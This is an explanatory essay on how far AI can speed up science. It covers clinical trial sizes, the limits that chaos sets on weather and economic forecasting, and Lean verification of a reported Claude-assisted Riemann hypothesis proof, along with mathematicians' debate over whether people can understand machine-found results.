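Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of those eleven months. Insight from years of earlier work on mRNA vaccines and related viruses had already saved much more time.

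AI has also helped design drugs that doctors have tested on patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could on average breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost about 20 millilitres. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

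Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients, measured as a standard deviation. This gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of evidence. If *d* is 0.1, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If *d* is 0.8, 25 are enough. So an AI that designed much stronger drugs could make trials much smaller, which would also make it quicker to find patients.

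A smaller trial doesn't necessarily have a shorter follow-up, though. To find out whether a cancer patient survives for five years, doctors have to wait five years. They can sometimes use an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but first they have to show that the sign predicts survival. Detecting rare side effects also requires many patients, however well the drug works. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing the harm.

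These delays matter most for drugs against ageing. Amodei notes that within his 5 to 10 years, scientists might develop treatments that double the human lifespan without yet knowing it. He thinks researchers may most need reliable measures of how fast a person is ageing, because they could then learn from a trial in months or years instead of decades. Better simulations of the human body might eventually replace some trials, but doctors would have to check a simulation's predictions against what happened to real patients before they could trust it.

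### Weather and economies: when small errors grow

In a *chaotic* system, a tiny error in measuring the present becomes a large error in predicting the future. While the error is small, it grows roughly as

error = *e*₀ × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

where *e*₀ is the error at the start, *t* is the time and *d* is how long the error takes to double. If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

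useful time = *d* × log₂(*E* ÷ *e*₀)

Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by *d* × log₂(1,000), or about ten doubling times. If the error doubles every hour, that is ten more hours. A millionfold improvement adds only 20 doubling times, and a billionfold improvement only 30. Extra intelligence doesn't extend the forecast unless it leads to better measurements or a better model of the system.

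Weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small features, such as a single storm cloud, double much sooner than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Each increase in detail can therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days, and each later one added half as much as the one before, even endless improvements would add no more than eight days. Atmospheric chaos can therefore make detailed forecasts beyond about two weeks impossible, rather than just more difficult.

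AI has nevertheless improved forecasts within that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, which had learned from about 40 years of weather records, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. Better forecasts were evidently possible from the available measurements than the conventional system produced, and a superintelligence might find further improvements.

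When chaos prevents a detailed prediction, a system with more insight might also choose a related question it could answer. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year, but climate scientists can estimate how often it rains there in April. Chaos limits preparation much less than it limits detailed predictions, so engineers can build a flood barrier without knowing the date of the next storm.

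Amodei suspects that economies resemble chaotic systems and that nobody could manage one centrally in much detail. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him, as a counterargument, that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now know enough about their customers to understand them better than any decentralised process could. But those companies can try different prices in different places and compare the results, whereas a government can't run the same year twice with two different tax rates. The United States has published quarterly figures for its total output only since 1947, which gives economists just over 300 observations, many of them from periods with very different technology and laws.

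People also react to economic forecasts, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. If a trusted AI announced that a bank would collapse on Friday, the bank's customers would withdraw their money before then. Better insight into how people respond might let the AI predict the effect of its own announcement, or suggest a policy that would work under many possible responses. To find out whether the policy worked, a government would probably have to try it in a few towns first and wait for the results.

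## Could human researchers understand the results?

If an AI system had ideas that no person would have had, people might still be able to check its results, learn the ideas behind them, or build on them. They could do one of these without the others. For example, a mathematician can check a long calculation without learning anything from it, and engineers use theorems without having read the proofs.

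### What a Lean proof guarantees

Results are easiest to check in mathematics, because a computer can do it. Mathematicians wanted this help long before AI could prove theorems. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and still couldn't certify the whole proof, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Hales then led a project to check every step by computer, and it finished in 2014.

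In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small part of the software, called the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from basic axioms or from something it has already accepted. The check is the same whether the author is a careful professor or an unreliable language model. A bug in the kernel could let a bad proof through. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

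The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what its author claims. For example, someone formalising the damaged chessboard puzzle might accidentally write that 32 dominoes, instead of 31, can't exactly cover the 62 squares. This has a valid one-line proof, because 32 dominoes cover 64 squares, and Lean would accept it even though it doesn't solve the puzzle.

Running more proof checkers doesn't reveal whether the theorem is the one intended. If three independent programs each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a faulty step, all three would miss it only one time in a billion, but they would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem every time. Somebody has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses and decide whether they match what was intended.

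### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The most important test of this kind of checking came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the *zeta function*, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except *s* = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a large number *x*, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than √*x* ln *x* ÷ (8π). About 37.6 billion primes are below a trillion, and the estimate of that count would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

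On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the theorem and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also confirmed that the proof relies on no extra assumptions (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

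The formal theorem matches the claim unusually closely. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis. That version is a few lines long and had been in the library for years, where any mathematician could inspect it, so nobody has to read the proof's 17 million lines to find out what they prove. The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions.

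Understanding the proof will take much longer. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 19 months to finish it. They might not learn much, because a formal proof spells out trivial steps in as much detail as important ones.

Alpöge himself admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly "higher-rank automorphic forms", according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). But he can explain some of the main decisions. He chose the general approach, and he credits Claude with working out how long one chain of constructions should be. Early reviewers think a core idea is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures to the whole numbers. Those conjectures include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a simpler setting, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s, so specialists at least know where to start.

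News reports often mention 250,000 pages but disagree about what the figure measures. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* gives it as the length of an early draft, and adds that Alpöge wanted to avoid publishing a "massive unreadable travesty of slop". Mint gives it as the total his work with AI produced. Alpöge later apologised for a joke about the figure, so it is a poor guide to the length of the argument.

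By December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its Millennium Prize for the proof. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced the proof, and said that no human fully understood it. The checks leave very little doubt that the classical hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why it is.

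### A result that OpenAI didn't announce

Even when people can check a result, they may not notice its importance. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication relies on a minimum size for circuits that check a list for repeated items. Computer scientists had been trying to prove a similar minimum for about fifty years, but when iXBT summarised the paper the next day, it described the minimum as already known.

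Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University realised this while reading the paper, and New Scientist reported their discovery on 4 December. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) summarises that report.

A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates that each combine one or two bits into a new bit. To check a list for repeats, a circuit takes in the list as *n* bits and outputs one bit for yes or no. It needs at least *n* − 1 gates to connect all the bits to the answer. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all tasks on *n* bits need vastly more, roughly 2ⁿ/*n* gates, because there are far more possible tasks than small circuits. But for any particular task whose answers are easy to check, nobody had proved that the number of gates must grow faster than in proportion to *n*. The best lower bound for circuits that can use any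 kind of two-input gate was about 3.1*n*.

According to Fakti.bg, the new lower bound is *n*(log *n*)ᵃ gates, where *a* is some fixed positive number. This eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of *n*, though *n* may have to be very large. If *a* were 0.1, using base-2 logarithms, the factor (log *n*)ᵃ would be only about 1.35 for a million bits and would not reach 2 until *n* had more than 300 digits.

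The bound may lead to progress on P versus NP, though it won't help anyone build a chip. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Finding a problem whose solutions are quick to check but that needs more gates than any fixed power of *n* would show that the answer is no. A fairly small circuit can check for repeats, so any progress would have to come from applying the method to harder problems. Williams calls the method a completely new framework, although he can't yet explain exactly how it works. Zamir guesses that the chance of somebody eventually settling P versus NP may have risen from 1% to 5%.

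The bound has weaker support than the Riemann proof. The Lean code covers part of the matrix result and doesn't extend to Boolean circuits. Zamir says the extra step needs little additional mathematics and that he is sure it is correct. A separate preprint on the bound appeared on 4 December, but no one had formally reviewed it. For now the bound remains a claim, though two leading experts take it very seriously.

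Outsiders noticed the bound within ten days, even though Zamir found the paper long, confusing and badly written. He doesn't know whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed it before publication, and OpenAI did not answer New Scientist's questions. The model's summary included the bound, but only as a step towards the result the model was asked for. A proof checker can't identify which results are important, because it checks a historic theorem and a routine lemma the same way.

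The same thing could easily happen with other papers. If an expert needs a month to study each of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, studying them all would take 60 years of expert time. Developers could ask a model to list its new intermediate results, but the model would have to judge what mathematicians find important, which is harder than proving a theorem they have already stated.

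### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Chess provides a direct test of whether people can learn ideas from a machine that plays much better than they do. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. When it chooses a move, it compares its best line of play with worse ones. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, *v*, such that

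*v* · *z*(best line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line)

for the positions along the two lines. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. The researchers preferred solutions in which most of the weights were zero. Each solution is a candidate *concept*, some quality that the better line has more of, even if there is no word for it.

They then removed concepts that people probably knew already, keeping those that were easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. They also tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.

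In the final experiment, four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. But each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement was a single puzzle. There was also no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the gain. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero preferred, so a player could score without being able to say why the move was good.

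The experiment is still good evidence that the best human players can learn some of a superhuman program's knowledge. It doesn't show how much they could learn, because the researchers selected the concepts that were easiest to teach. Mathematicians may also have a harder time than chess players. A grandmaster can see a new idea at work in a few moves on a familiar board, but understanding a new mathematical idea may take years of preparation.

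### The Fields medallists' letter

Many mathematicians worry that people won't get the chance to learn. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He and 24 other Fields medallists had signed it, and by 16 September it had more than 7,200 signatures.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight". A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas, often for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies are now producing solutions too quickly for this to happen, often without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work. They warn that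 mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also say that AI could help people understand mathematics, depending on how its developers use it.

In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, likens the difference to that between climbing Mount Everest and being dropped on the summit. The article adds that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

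Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from his own childhood of how much people learn from working on a problem. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and began by looking at the differences between cubes:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
- Their differences are 7, 19, 37, 61.
- The differences of those are 12, 18, 24.
- The differences of those are 6 and 6.

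He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row, and that the constant is *n*! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't help with Fermat's theorem, but he understood the subject much better when a teacher later covered it.

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He refused to sign the letter mainly because it treats understanding as the proper goal of mathematics and problem-solving as a way to reach it. He and many other mathematicians are closer to the opposite view, and he doesn't want to tell those mathematicians that they are wrong.

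Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach to Navier–Stokes that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having any access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Even if true, the denial doesn't answer the medallists' main argument, which would apply equally to a proof the model found without help.

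Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, a rival company, did answer that argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he writes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no one person can completely absorb. He thinks a machine's proofs may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have rewarded people for how many papers they publish. He thinks the letter missed a chance to propose changing that.

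### Building on a machine's proof

The medallists' fear hasn't come true for every result. OpenAI's original disproof of the unit-distance conjecture didn't specify how far the exponent exceeds 1. OpenAI's announcement reported that Will Sawin had already shown the excess can be 0.014, over 10³⁵ times the value in the simplified proof. He must have understood the machine's idea well to improve the result that much, and he did so almost at once. Others soon applied the idea to the sum-product conjecture.

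The unit-distance proof was short enough for Sawin to read and used number theory he already knew, advantages that readers of the Riemann proof lack. The August quantum proof was harder to build on, even for Henry Yuen, whose work it extended. So the length of a proof and the familiarity of its ideas seem to matter more than whether a person or a machine found it. This is encouraging for the results so far, but less so for a superintelligence, whose best work might be both long and unfamiliar.

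People can also build on a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In a later version, testing a 100-digit number takes at most about 106,000 checks. If Alpöge's generalised result holds up, it would prove that the test is always right, and people could rely on it without reading his code. Many other results that assume the hypothesis would also become theorems.

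This works because mathematicians had already worked out what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that people can generally rely on a supply of answers, because without the crucial understanding they can't work out what to ask. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile says in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof could also complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", but only if it is understood as well as correct.
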